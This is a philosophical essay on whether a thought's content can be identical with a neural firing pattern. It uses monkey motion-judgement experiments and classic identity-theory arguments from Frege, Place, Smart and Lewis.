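# Can the content of a thought be identified with a neural firing pattern?

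## What would it mean for a thought to be a firing pattern?

A person watches moving dots on a screen and judges that they are moving to the right. As she does so, some neurons in her brain fire differently than they would if she judged that the dots were moving to the left. According to the mind–brain identity theory, mental states and processes are states and processes of the brain, and do not merely accompany them. If that is right, her judgement might be a particular pattern of firing. Some philosophers accept that the judgement depends on the firing but deny that it is the firing. Part of this disagreement is real, and part arises because "judgement", "pattern" and "is" can each be read in more than one way here.

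The example comes from a laboratory task. In the version that Shadlen and Gold (2004) describe, a monkey decides whether the net motion in a cloud of dots is rightward or leftward. Experimenters set the difficulty by choosing what percentage of the dots move together; the rest appear and disappear at random places. Even a dot that moves with the others lasts only about 40 milliseconds before it reappears somewhere else, so the monkey has to judge the motion of the whole cloud and can't just follow a single dot. It answers by looking at one of two targets. Treating its choice as the same sort of judgement as the human viewer's is an assumption, though a modest one as long as "judgement" means a short-lived perceptual judgement and not a lasting belief, such as the belief that Paris is in France. "Thought" covers both, since it means any mental event or state that represents the world as being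 some way.

### Spikes, rates and patterns

Neurons act on one another mainly through spikes, brief electrical impulses. One spike looks much like another, so what changes from moment to moment is which neurons fire, how much and when. In area MT, a region of the visual cortex, most neurons fire more when things move in a particular direction, each with its own direction. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) recorded from such neurons while monkeys judged motion that was barely strong enough to see.

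Researchers usually describe neural activity by its firing rate, a term with at least three definitions. Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, distinguishes the following: the number of spikes from one neuron divided by the length of the recording; the average number of spikes across many neurons in a short window; and the average for one neuron across many repetitions of the same trial. All three are averages that researchers compute from spike times. A population pattern is then a list of numbers, one for each neuron. For two hundred neurons, the list can be pictured as a point in a space with two hundred dimensions.

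A toy case shows how much depends on the choice of description. Suppose the viewer makes the same judgement on three occasions, each lasting one second, and that only three neurons matter. Neuron A fires more for rightward motion, neuron C fires more for leftward motion, and neuron B responds equally to both. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Occasion | A: spike times (ms) | B: spike times (ms) | C: spike times (ms) | Counts (A, B, C) |
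|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 340, 560, 780 | 200, 600 | 900 | (4, 2, 1) |
| 2 | 50, 90, 130, 950 | 400, 420 | 100 | (4, 2, 1) |
| 3 | 60, 180, 310, 450, 590, 720, 880 | 250, 700 | 140, 390, 640, 910 | (7, 2, 4) |

Counting spikes over the whole second gives the same pattern on occasions 1 and 2 and a different one on occasion 3, while keeping the spike times gives three different patterns. Even counting each half-second separately distinguishes occasion 1, with (2, 1, 0) followed by (2, 1, 1), from occasion 2, with (3, 2, 1) followed by (1, 0, 0). Averaging the counts over the three occasions gives (5, 2, 2), a pattern that never occurred. Subtracting C's count from A's and ignoring B gives 3 every time. We therefore can't say whether her brain did the same thing on each occasion until we specify how finely to describe its activity and over what stretch of time.

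Real recordings have the same feature. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded from up to 203 neurons at once while two monkeys judged dot motion. The neurons were in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex where activity builds up before an eye movement. Neuroscientists had long averaged such recordings over many trials because single neurons are noisy, and the averages rise in a smooth ramp whose slope depends on the strength of the motion. Steinemann and colleagues instead took a weighted sum of all the neurons on each trial (subtracting C from A is a very small weighted sum). These single-trial signals wandered up and down rather than ramping smoothly, much as one would expect if the brain were adding up noisy evidence until the total reached a limit. Averaging had removed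 the wandering, which is thought to explain why the same display leads to different choices at different times. If a particular judgement is a particular firing pattern, then the trial average is a poor candidate for it, because nothing in the animal's head had that shape when it made the judgement.

### The judging and what is judged

"Judgement" can mean a brief event that begins when the viewer makes up her mind. It can also mean what she judges, namely that the dots are moving to the right. Philosophers call this the content. It can be true or false, and a second viewer can judge the same thing.

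She might also wonder whether the dots are moving to the right, or close her eyes and imagine that they are. The content would be the same, but her attitude to it would be different. *Mental Representation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the representational theory of mind, on which believing that Elvis is dead, fearing it and regretting it are different relations to the same representation. If a firing pattern is her judgement that the dots are moving right, it has to differ both from the pattern for judging "left" and from the pattern for merely imagining "right". The dot experiments mostly compare judging "right" with judging "left", so they provide very little evidence about the difference between judging and imagining.

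The vehicle is the physical thing that carries a content, as ink carries a written sentence. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, mentions population activity, single neurons and synchronised firing among the vehicles that theorists have proposed, and says that theorists usually distinguish vehicles by their effects on later processing. He also lists constraints that most theorists accept. One is that misrepresentation must be possible. Steinemann and colleagues included trials with no net motion, and the monkeys still chose a direction, so the activity that goes with a judgement can differ from the activity that goes with the display. Another constraint is that a representation can be about something distant. For example, the viewer's judgement is about dots on a screen, not the state of her retina or area MT.

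*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) reports largely separate neural signals for when a monkey finishes judging the direction of moving dots and which direction it chooses. The researchers trained two monkeys to look at a neutral target once they had decided, and only later to show which direction they had chosen. From 3,566 LIP neurons, recorded over 31 sessions, the researchers derived one set of weights that tracked when the decision ended and another that tracked which direction was chosen. The two sets were almost at right angles (the mean cosine between them was 0.014 in one monkey and 0.017 in the other, where 0 is a right angle), and largely different neurons contributed to each. Activity can therefore be part of making a judgement without having much to do with what is judged. The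 paper uses "content" to mean the choice of direction, which is narrower than the philosophers' use. The researchers also interpret the LIP signals as commitments to particular eye movements, in which case a pattern in LIP might be closer to an intention to look right than to the thought that the dots are going right.

### Types and tokens

The string 1 1 2, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, contains three numeral tokens but only two types, because 1 occurs twice. Two viewers who both judge that the dots are moving to the right make two token judgements of one type, as does one viewer who makes that judgement on Monday and again on Tuesday. Firing patterns also come in types and tokens. The spikes on occasion 1 in the table are a token event. "Counts of (4, 2, 1)" is a type with tokens on occasions 1 and 2, and "a difference of 3 between A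 and C" is a wider type with tokens on all three occasions. To identify tokens is to claim that this judgement is that burst of firing. To identify types is to make the much stronger claim that being a judgement of this kind and being firing of that kind are one property.

### Ways of being connected

Identity is only one way a judgement could be related to neural firing, and evidence for another relation is easily mistaken for evidence of identity.

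Correlation is the easiest link to establish between a firing pattern and the content of a thought. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex fire more for bars tilted at a certain angle, and people often conclude that the firing rate encodes the angle. But Brette points out that the level of oxygen in the blood also varies with the angle, and nobody thinks the brain computes with blood oxygen.

Showing that neural activity causes a judgement requires intervening on that activity. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) report that chemical damage to area MT made monkeys worse at judging the direction of dots, and that electrical stimulation of direction-selective neurons there could sway the judgements. So MT activity helps cause the judgement. This link between firing and judgement gives an identity theorist some support, but it also raises a problem. A cause is normally a different event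 from its effect, so if firing in MT causes the judgement, the judgement would seem to be something that happens later, unless "the judgement" names a longer process that includes the MT activity as an early part.

Realisation is the relation between a role and whatever fills it. A mousetrap, for example, is any device that catches mice, whether it uses a spring or a cage. We might similarly define the judgement that the dots are moving right by its typical causes (dots moving right in front of open eyes) and its typical effects (looking right or saying "right"). A neural state with those causes and effects then realises the judgement. More than one kind of neural state might do so, which is called variable realisation.

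Mental properties supervene on physical ones if two things cannot differ mentally without differing physically. Bennett's *Supervenience* (2025) explains that philosophers normally take this to mean that physical duplicates must be mental duplicates, though people who think alike may differ physically. This claim is much weaker than identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), nearly everyone accepts some version of it, even dualists in the tradition of Descartes, who can say that laws of nature tie a non-physical mind to the brain. It also leaves open why mental differences require physical ones. The physical base may also extend beyond the brain. In Bennett's example, the shapes on a dollar bill depend only on the ink, but whether it is a dollar depends on who printed it.

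With identity there is only one thing, under two descriptions. U. T. Place, one of the first identity theorists, compared the claim that consciousness is a brain process with the claim that lightning is a motion of electric charges. The two expressions differ in meaning and people apply them on different grounds, yet there are not two events in the sky. Identity in this strict sense obeys Leibniz's law: if A is B, then whatever is true of A is true of B. In symbols,

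$$a = b \;\rightarrow\; \forall F\,\bigl(F(a) \leftrightarrow F(b)\bigr).$$

Under this law, critics need only find one property that the judgement has and the firing lacks, or the reverse. Defenders must also accept some odd-sounding sentences. For example, if the judgement is a burst of firing behind the viewer's left ear, then the judgement is behind her left ear.

The critic cannot show that the content of a thought and a firing pattern are two things by pointing out that someone knows about one and not the other. The viewer, for example, knows what she judges but knows nothing about her neurons. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, a visitor may know that the professor of anatomy hiccups in lectures without knowing that the dean does, even though the professor is the dean. What people know about a thing depends on the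 description under which they think of it, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* excludes such properties from its statement of the law.

### Five claims

With these distinctions in hand, "her judgement is a firing pattern" turns out to be at least five claims:

1. Content identity: what she judges, that the dots are moving to the right, is itself a firing pattern.
2. Type identity: judging that the dots are moving to the right is the same property as having firing of one particular kind, in any creature that can make the judgement.
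3. Restricted type identity: the same holds within a species, or within one person, or within one person for a limited time.
4. Token identity: the judgement she has just made is some particular neural event.
5. Structural identity: making the judgement is having activity that occupies a certain place in a more abstract structure, whichever neurons supply it.

Type identity entails its restricted versions and token identity. Token identity does not entail type identity, since each judgement could be a neural event without those events having anything interesting in common. Someone can reject content identity and still hold any of the other views.

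Recording neural activity would do little to support or refute the claim that a thought's content is identical to a firing pattern. The test is Leibniz's law, by which identical things share all their properties. The obvious objection is that many people can share the same content, while a neural event occurs in only one person's head.

Type identity is easier to test experimentally. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, compares it with the claim that everything that is water is H2O and everything that is H2O is water. One clear case of the same judgement with a different kind of firing, or of that kind of firing without the judgement, would refute it. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain was very probably such an exception, given how much the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs differ. But it is hard to settle whether two firing patterns are of different kinds,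 because a critic can always find a difference by describing them in more detail, and a defender can always find a similarity by describing them in less. Evidence against type identity therefore needs a level of detail chosen on independent grounds, for instance because the rest of the brain responds to the number of spikes but not to their exact timing (or the other way round).

Restricted type identity began as a reply to Putnam. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" do not conflict if they are about different weeks, and that pain might similarly be one state in humans and another in molluscs. For creatures with a nervous system of type S, the claim needs mental state M and physical state P to go together without exception:

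$$S(x) \rightarrow \bigl(M(x) \leftrightarrow P(x)\bigr).$$

Even a perfect match of this sort would only be a correlation, and getting from it to "M is P" would take a further argument. Variation within the chosen limits would count against the claim, for example if one viewer made the same judgement twice in a week with relevantly different firing. A defender can narrow the limits again, but each narrowing makes the claim less informative, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that with enough narrowing it becomes token identity. Narrowing also might not remove the variation before that point. Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that, for all anyone then knew, a single person's brain at a single moment might be able to realise the same thought in very different ways.

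That variation is compatible with token identity. Donald Davidson held that each mental event is a physical event, while denying that strict laws connect mental kinds with physical ones. A judgement would count against token identity if no neural event occurred at the right time with the right causes and effects, or if the judgement had a property that no neural event could have. The claim may also be hard to make precise, because the viewer's brain contains many overlapping events during the second in question, from the spikes of a few dozen cells lasting a tenth of a second to the activity of the whole cortex. A defender needs a reason for picking one of them.

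Structural identity could fail in two ways. The structure might change while the judgement stays the same, which long recordings could test. The judgement might also change without any change in the structure. Suppose that the patterns for all the directions of motion lie on a ring, with neighbouring directions next to each other. Rotating the ring by half a turn puts "left" where "right" used to be but leaves the distances between the patterns unchanged, so those distances alone cannot determine which of the two the viewer is judging. Something else has to link positions on the ring to directions in the world, and it may not be part of the firing at all.

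## Can a content itself be a firing pattern, or only be carried by one?

The standard argument against content identity, the claim that what the viewer judges is itself a firing pattern, uses Leibniz's law:

1. What she judges is true or false. It entails other things, for example that the dots are moving. A second viewer can judge it too.
2. A burst of firing happens in one person's head, lasts for a certain time and has a certain rate. Nobody else can have that burst.
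3. If what she judges were a burst of firing, whatever is true of one would be true of the other.
4. So what she judges is not a burst of firing.

### Frege on what can be true

The classic defence of the first premise is *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918), in which the German logician Gottlob Frege asked what sort of thing can be true or false. People call pictures true, but a picture of Cologne Cathedral is true or false only if someone means it to match the cathedral, and even then it is really the claim that it matches that is true or false. People also call sentences true, but a sentence is a series of sounds, and to call it true is to say that its sense is true. Frege used "thought" for whatever can be true or false in this basic way. His thoughts are therefore contents, whereas grasping a thought and judging it to be true are mental events. Someone who asks "Are the dots moving right?"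 and someone who answers "Yes" grasp the same thought, but only the person who answers judges it to be true.

Frege argued that contents, unlike sensations, can't belong to just one person. If each of us had a private Pythagorean theorem, nobody could contradict anybody else about it. Two mathematicians who disagreed would be like two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine, when each means the note in his own pocket. Frege was attacking the idea that contents are items in consciousness, but his argument works just as well against identifying them with neural events, which also belong to one person. If what each person judges were their own neural firing, someone who judged "right" would not be disagreeing with someone who judged "left".

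Two people watching the same screen at the same moment are the clearest case of shared content. Frege held that the time of speaking is part of what a sentence expresses, so "the dots are moving right" expresses different thoughts on Monday and Tuesday. A viewer's judgements on the two days are of the same type only in the looser sense that each represents the dots on the screen at that time as moving right.

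The fact that contents can be true does not settle whether they can be firing patterns, because we call judgements true as well as what people judge. If a person's true judgement is a neural event, then some neural event is true. That sounds odd, but the event could be true in the same derivative way as a line of ink, which is true because what it expresses is true.

A defender of content identity might instead identify the content with a type of firing, such as "counts of (4, 2, 1)" in the toy table, rather than a particular burst. Two people could both have firing of that type, and a type has no single place or duration, so the point about sharing no longer applies. But the content and the type still differ in what they entail. If someone's neurons have counts of (4, 2, 1), it follows that neuron A fired more than neuron C, whereas nothing about neurons follows from the dots moving right.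 A type of firing also isn't true or false by itself. The claim that it occurs in someone's brain is true or false, but that claim could be true while the dots are moving left. This seems to me the most secure part of the case, because it does not depend on how finely we describe the firing.

Frege went further and placed contents in a "third realm", neither physical nor mental, where they are timelessly true or false. Many readers find this hard to accept, and *Demythologizing the Third Realm* (Rousse 2015) proposes that language enables us to grasp Frege's thoughts. But the argument requires only the negative conclusion, not a third realm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, philosophers typically take contents to be abstract objects, such as propositions or sets. Someone who denies that abstract objects exist can't identify contents with firing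 either, because on that view there are no contents to identify.

The argument does not rule out identifying the states that have contents with firing patterns. Frege wrote that, although the content is not in the thinker's consciousness, something in her consciousness must aim at it. He also held that a content has effects only when someone grasps it and takes it to be true. If the viewer looks right because of what she judges, then her judging moves her eyes, and that judging could be a neural event. When a melon weighs three kilograms, the number three is not in the melon, but weighing three kilograms is a physical property of it. Judging that the dots are moving right could likewise be a physical property of the viewer, even though what she judges is not physical.

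### Green images and moving dots

It is also a mistake to use Leibniz's law to argue that, because the dots are moving right and nothing in the viewer's brain is, her judgement is not in her brain. Moving right is a property of the dots, not of her judgement or its content. Frege made the same point about ideas. An idea of a green meadow is not green, and an idea of a 100-kilogram shell weighs nothing.

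Place called this mistake the "phenomenological fallacy". He described it as supposing that people who report how things look are describing what is on "a peculiar sort of internal cinema or television screen" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the identity theory).

Mental images make the fallacy more tempting. Suppose someone imagines a flag with yellow, green and purple stripes. Something seems to be striped, but nothing in the brain is. J. J. C. Smart, another early identity theorist, replied that the experience of having an image exists but the image does not. He compared images to the average plumber, who is not an actual person; sentences about the average plumber are really about plumbers. The experience of having a striped image is not itself striped, so it could be a brain process. On Smart's account, a person who reports an orange after-image means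 that something is going on in her like what goes on when she sees an orange in good light. That description leaves open whether what is going on is physical.

David Chalmers objected that Smart's phrase "something is going on" covers too much if read broadly, and no longer supports Smart's conclusion if limited to experiences. Smart replied that he meant what *typically* goes on at such times, which rules out the beating of the heart. The dispute matters a good deal for what experiences are like but less for judgements, since when a person judges that dots are moving, no one is tempted to look for a moving thing inside her.

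A vehicle can still share features with what it represents. In experiments in the 1970s, the time people took to examine or manipulate figures in their minds depended on the figures' size and orientation. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn concluded that mental images represent somewhat as pictures do, while Zenon Pylyshyn argued that sentence-like representations could explain the same results. Kosslyn did not believe in literal pictures in the head. The "distance" between two parts of an image might be the number of computational steps needed to combine information about them. So we need evidence beyond the content itself to show that a vehicle resembles what it represents.

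### Does a brain judge anything?

Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein think it makes no sense to say that a brain, or a part of one, thinks. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made this case in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their targets included Francis Crick, who wrote of the brain believing things, and Antonio Damasio, who wrote of it making decisions. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), Bennett and Hacker call this the "mereological fallacy", which means ascribing to a part what only the whole can have, such as saying that an aeroplane's engines fly.

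They accept that some psychological words apply to parts of the body, since a leg can hurt. But they argue that words like "believe" and "think" are tied to the behaviour that entitles us to use them. For example, a child thinks that the cat is under the sofa if she sees it run there and toddles over to look for it. Her prefrontal cortex can't toddle, look or be puzzled when there is no cat, so nothing would count as its believing or failing to believe that the cat is there. They also reject talk of a neural code, on the grounds that a code needs conventions between those who encode and those who decode, and neurons have none. We can work out a tree's age from its rings, but that doesn't mean anything encoded the age there.

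According to Bennett and Hacker, Daniel Dennett agreed in his reply that parts of the brain do not have fully fledged beliefs, but thought that some of them do things so much like guessing and deciding that scientists may reasonably stretch those words to cover them. He said that just as a small child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor, part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. He added that this way of talking has helped scientists find hypotheses worth testing. Bennett and Hacker answered that it explains nothing, and asked whether a sort-of belief gives part of a brain a reason to act or only a sort of reason.

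John Searle replied that the brain is part of a person's body and not part of the person. If the error were about parts and wholes, he argued, it should disappear when we ascribe thoughts to the whole body, yet we don't say that bodies think. Bennett and Hacker answered that the relevant whole is the human being, of whom the brain is as much a part as the arms and legs. Searle does seem to have shown that the appeal to parts and wholes is not enough by itself. The argument rests on the tie between psychological words and behaviour, and it is open to doubt whether ordinary usage should bind scientists so tightly. *The Nonsense View*, a chapter on the dispute, concludes that the criticism fails by its own standards.

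Even if Bennett and Hacker are right about usage, the identity theorist can agree that the viewer judges, not her cortex, and still hold that the judging goes on in her cortex. Similarly, a person digests her lunch, but the digesting goes on in her gut. Bennett and Hacker would resist the comparison because they distinguish the workings of the brain from the animal's exercise of its abilities. An aeroplane's flying, for example, does not go on inside its engines, and the disagreement is over whether judging is more like that or more like digesting.

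I think the dot judgement is more like digesting. The monkeys that So and colleagues trained finished deciding before they could show which direction they had chosen, so at that point nothing in their outward behaviour distinguished "right" from "left". It might be true that a monkey counts as having chosen "right" only because it can go on to look right, but that concerns what makes the event a judgement, not where the event takes place. Bennett and Hacker are more convincing about knowledge, which they take to be a set of abilities, since the ability to find Paris on a map is not a half-second burst of firing. Something similar may hold for long-term plans. *No intentions in the brain* (2019) treats talk of intentions as a way of recognising patterns that extend through space and time.

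Wittgenstein himself raises a more radical possibility in the posthumous collection *Zettel* (Wittgenstein, 1967). He supposes that nothing in the brain corresponds to thinking, so nobody could tell what a person is thinking by examining the brain. He assumes that when he talks or writes, impulses go out from his brain in an order that matches his thoughts, but he asks why that order should continue further in, towards the centre. He imagines a plant whose seeds always produce the same kind of plant, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant and only the seed's history tells us what will grow. He then asks why recognising a man one met years ago should require any trace in the nervous system.

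Commentators disagree about what Wittgenstein meant. Colin McGinn took him to be suggesting that the brain might turn out to be oatmeal. McDonough (2004), in *Wittgenstein, German Organicism, Chaos, and the Center of Life*, reads the passage as a doctrine of emergence, on which order in thought and language arises from something without that order. McDonough also questions the usual assumption that the "centre" is in the brain.

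If the remark is about brains, experiments can count against it, and those on judgements about moving dots do. Activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) varies with the direction a monkey is about to report, so there is order in the brain upstream of the commands to the eye muscles. But these recordings don't test another idea in the plant example, that two things with the same present structure might produce different results because their histories differ. Wenzel's *Does Thought Happen In The Brain?* takes a middle position, that thought exists in the brain but reading it takes more than the brain.

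### Contents as a scale for states of mind

Perhaps contents are only labels for states of mind, as numbers are for temperatures. Paul Churchland suggested this in 1979, comparing "believes that *p*" with "has a temperature of *n* degrees". Robert Stalnaker took up the analogy in the 1980s, and Robert Matthews worked it out at length in *The Measure of Mind* (2007).

Bathwater at 40 degrees Celsius is at 104 degrees Fahrenheit, by the formula

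$$F = 1.8\,C + 32.$$

Water at 40 °C is also at 104 °F, but neither number is part of the water. The numbers are useful because their order matches the order from colder to hotter. Some of their other features don't correspond to anything in the water. For example, 40 is twice 20, but water at 40 °C is not twice as hot as water at 20 °C, and the ratio changes on the Fahrenheit scale, where the figures are 104 and 68. Similarly, some of the contents we use to describe people entail others, and these entailments roughly match the ways in which one state of mind leads to another. Someone who judges that the dots are moving right will usually agree that they are moving.

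The match depends on choosing a fine enough scale. In an example of Frege's, a man who doesn't know that "Dr Lauben" and "Gustav Lauben" name the same person accepts that Dr Lauben has been wounded but denies that Gustav Lauben has. Frege concluded that the two sentences express different thoughts. Stalnaker treated a content as the set of possible situations in which it is true. If two names for one man pick him out in every possible situation, as is commonly held, then the two sentences have the same content on Stalnaker's account. All truths of mathematics also share a single content, since they are true in every possible situation. A defender of the measurement view must either choose a finer scale or explain the man's confusion in some other way.

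If the analogy is right, asking which firing pattern is the content is like asking which part of 40-degree bathwater is the number 40. The analogy would then rule out identifying content with a firing pattern, and explain why identity theorists lose nothing by giving up that claim. It doesn't affect the other identity claims. In a simple gas, temperature readings measure the average energy of the moving molecules. We still need to find out what we are measuring when we assign contents to thoughts. It could be a firing pattern, something more abstract, or partly a relation between the brain and its surroundings.

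The viewer's judgment also differs from a temperature in that it can be mistaken, as it is if she judges "right" when the dots are going left. Assigning her state the content "right" therefore determines when she is wrong, as well as placing the state in an order among her other states. Something has to justify assigning it "right" rather than "left", and the analogy with temperature does not provide that justification.

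### What neuroscientists mean by "represents"

When neuroscientists say that activity in MT represents the direction of motion, they are not saying that a direction is a firing pattern. They mean that the two are related in certain ways. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for such claims under four headings: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Let $s$ be the feature of interest, such as the direction of the dots, $r$ the neural response and $n$ some other feature, such as brightness. Then

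$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)},\qquad \text{invariance}=1-\frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something, and $I$ is mutual information, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given". Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the dots go right or left equally often, so there is one bit of uncertainty about their direction, and a group of neurons has four equally common firing patterns, two that occur only with rightward motion and two only with leftward motion. The pattern always reveals the direction, so sensitivity is 1. Specificity is ½, because there are two bits of uncertainty about the pattern and knowing the direction removes only one. Invariance to brightness is 0 if the brightness of the dots determines which of a direction's two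 patterns occurs, and 1 if chance determines it. Activity can therefore carry perfect information about direction even though more than one pattern goes with each direction.

Functionality means that the brain uses the information, for instance in choosing where to look. Pohl and colleagues point out that statistics alone can't establish this, because activity may carry information about the dots without contributing to anything the animal does. They count the experiments in which stimulating MT swayed monkeys' judgements as strong evidence of functionality. This requirement also gives neuroscientists an answer to Bennett and Hacker's tree example, since the rings carry information about the tree's age but the tree doesn't use it. This sense of "represents" doesn't require conventions or a brain that understands what its neurons are doing.

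This sense is still limited. Pohl and colleagues mainly discuss representations that carry information about how the world is, and note that imaginings and goals can occur independently of how the world is. They say their framework is not designed to answer the philosophical question of what a representation is. Some critics doubt how much the notion of representation explains. According to Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that an earlier paper by Pohl and others (2024) overstated the benefits of positing neural representations.

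The limit of the three formulas is clearest in cases of error. Pohl and colleagues allow for inaccurate representations, such as those of a person who is bad at telling beeches from other trees, and they expect sensitivity to be below 1 in such cases. But suppose the dots move left and a monkey's neurons fire as they usually do when the dots move right. We would like to say that the activity misrepresents the dots as moving right, but one could instead say that it correctly represents something looser, such as "probably moving right, given a noisy signal". The formulas give the same values on either description, since they depend only on how often the directions, the firing patterns and other features such as brightness occur together.

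## Why hold that thoughts are brain states and not just accompanied by them?

The viewer's act of judging might be a firing pattern even if the content of her judgment is not. A dualist can accept every recording from MT and LIP and still deny that the act is a firing pattern. Epiphenomenalists hold that brain events cause mental events, which cause nothing physical. Parallelists hold that brain events and mental events are correlated but neither causes the other. Both can expect the same recordings as an identity theorist, so the case for identity must rest on more than the recordings.

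### Lightning, tides and fossils

In the 1950s most philosophers thought that logic alone ruled out identifying mental states with brain states. "Pain" and "brain process" differ in meaning, and one can suppose without contradiction that a man is in pain while nothing happens in his brain. Place (1956) replied in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* that this argument confuses two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but someone has to look at the table to find out that "His table is an old packing case" is true. The table and the packing case are still the same object. Place took "consciousness is a process in the brain" to be a hypothesis of this second kind, which could turn out false.

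Place's comparison with lightning fits the case better than the table does, because looking harder at a flash does not reveal electric charges, just as attending harder to an experience does not reveal nerve impulses. Correlation alone does not show that there is one event and not two. The tides are correlated with the phases of the moon, but a record of the tides is not a record of the moon's phases. Place held that we count two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific account directly explains why people make the everyday observation. In the case of lightning, moving charges produce the light that leads people to report a flash.

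By Place's test, an identity theorist has to explain what people report. His example was a stationary light that seems to move. The physiologist needs to show that the brain process behind the report is the kind that normally occurs when the person watches something that is really moving. The same would apply to a viewer who reports rightward motion in a display of dots with no net motion. But an epiphenomenalist can accept this whole explanation and add that the brain process causes the experience as well as the report.

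In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) conceded that no experiment could decide whether thoughts are brain states or are only accompanied by them. Experiments can show that the relevant organ is the brain and not the heart or the liver. Beyond that, he thought the choice resembled the one between ordinary geology and the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist, that the earth came into being about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence can refute Gosse's theory, but under it we have to accept millions of facts about fossils without explanation.

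Smart thought dualism also left something unexplained, because it needs laws that connect brain processes with experiences, and nothing else in science explains those laws. Herbert Feigl, another early identity theorist, called the experiences at the end of such laws "nomological danglers" ("nomological" means "relating to laws"). Smart expected the basic laws of nature to concern simple things such as particles, and found it incredible that some should concern arrangements of perhaps billions of neurons. If experiences are brain processes, these laws are unnecessary, because "you cannot correlate something with itself". A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not Bill Sikes the burglar with Bill Sikes, since they are the same man.

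Smart admitted that much of this was "a confession of faith", and simplicity settles the question only if there is no good argument for dualism. A dualist can also try to make the laws less strange. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers supposed that experiences are built from simpler ingredients, which basic laws connect with the basic physical entities. That answers the objection about billions of neurons, but it comes close to panpsychism, the view that mind or its ingredients are present everywhere.

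### From experiences to beliefs

Place and Smart were writing about pains, after-images and how things look. Place had "little doubt" that believing, knowing and intending were dispositions to behave, as Gilbert Ryle and Wittgenstein had suggested. He later resisted attempts to extend the identity theory to them. He compared these dispositions to a car's horsepower. A parked car has its horsepower, but it would be odd to look under the bonnet for an event that is the horsepower.

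David Armstrong extended the theory in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). He agreed with the behaviourists that words for mental states have a logical connection with behaviour, but he took the states to be the inner causes of behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined a mental state as one that tends to make a person behave in certain ways. Science then has to determine what these causes are, and Armstrong held that they are states of the central nervous system. Smart later came to accept this view.

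The judgement about the dots doesn't fit neatly into either of Place's two groups, experiences and dispositions. How the dots look to the viewer is an experience, and her belief that Paris is in France is plausibly a disposition, since she has it while asleep. But her judgement starts at a particular moment and soon ends, so Place's reason for leaving out beliefs doesn't clearly apply to it. It is a central case for Armstrong, because he thought that perceiving something is coming to believe it through the senses.

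### Lewis and the bicycle lock

On Smart's argument, people can accept the identity for the sake of simplicity. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), David Lewis claimed that anyone who thinks physical events have purely physical explanations is committed to the identity.

He used a combination lock for a bicycle chain as his model. To call the lock "unlocked" is to say that it is in the state that setting the combination typically causes, and that typically makes the lock open when someone pulls gently. Suppose we take the lock apart and find that setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs, and that the lock opens when the slots are lined up. Then, for locks of this make, being unlocked *is* having the slots lined up. This identity follows from what "unlocked" means and how the lock works, so we don't have to assume it for the sake of simplicity.

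Applied to the dots, the argument runs:

1. Judging that the dots are moving right is, by definition, the state with that judgement's typical causes (seeing dots move right) and effects (saying "right" or looking right), including its links to her other mental states.
2. In this viewer, a certain neural state has those causes and effects.
3. So, in this viewer, judging that the dots are moving right is that neural state.

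The word "typically" allows for exceptions. Lewis mentions a complete paralytic, who has experiences but can't show them, and a perfect actor, who shows every sign of an experience he isn't having. Similarly, a viewer could judge "right" while paralysed and unable to answer, or when the dots have no net motion.

Lewis's 1966 argument was about experiences, but he recommended treating supposed dispositions in the same way. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) he applied the method to common-sense psychology as a whole. Suppose we write down everything people take for granted about the mind as one long statement $T(m_1,\dots,m_k)$, where each $m$ is a term for a mental state. The mental states are then whatever states, taken together, make the statement true:

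$$(m_1,\dots,m_k) = \text{the unique } (x_1,\dots,x_k) \text{ such that } T(x_1,\dots,x_k).$$

If neural states $n_1,\dots,n_k$ turn out to make it true, then $m_1=n_1$, $m_2=n_2$ and so on. It matters that the states are handled together because a judgement has few effects by itself. The viewer says "right" only if she also wants to answer honestly, and a state counts as a desire to answer honestly partly because of how it works with judgements.

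An epiphenomenalist might say that the judgement is a non-physical side effect of the neural state, so reliably tied to it that it counts as a cause of her answer too. Lewis replied by comparing such a side effect to a machine's "power on" light, which may go on whenever current flows to the motor but doesn't make the motor turn. Such side effects might exist, but they would never make anyone say "right", so they wouldn't be judgements as the first premise defines them.

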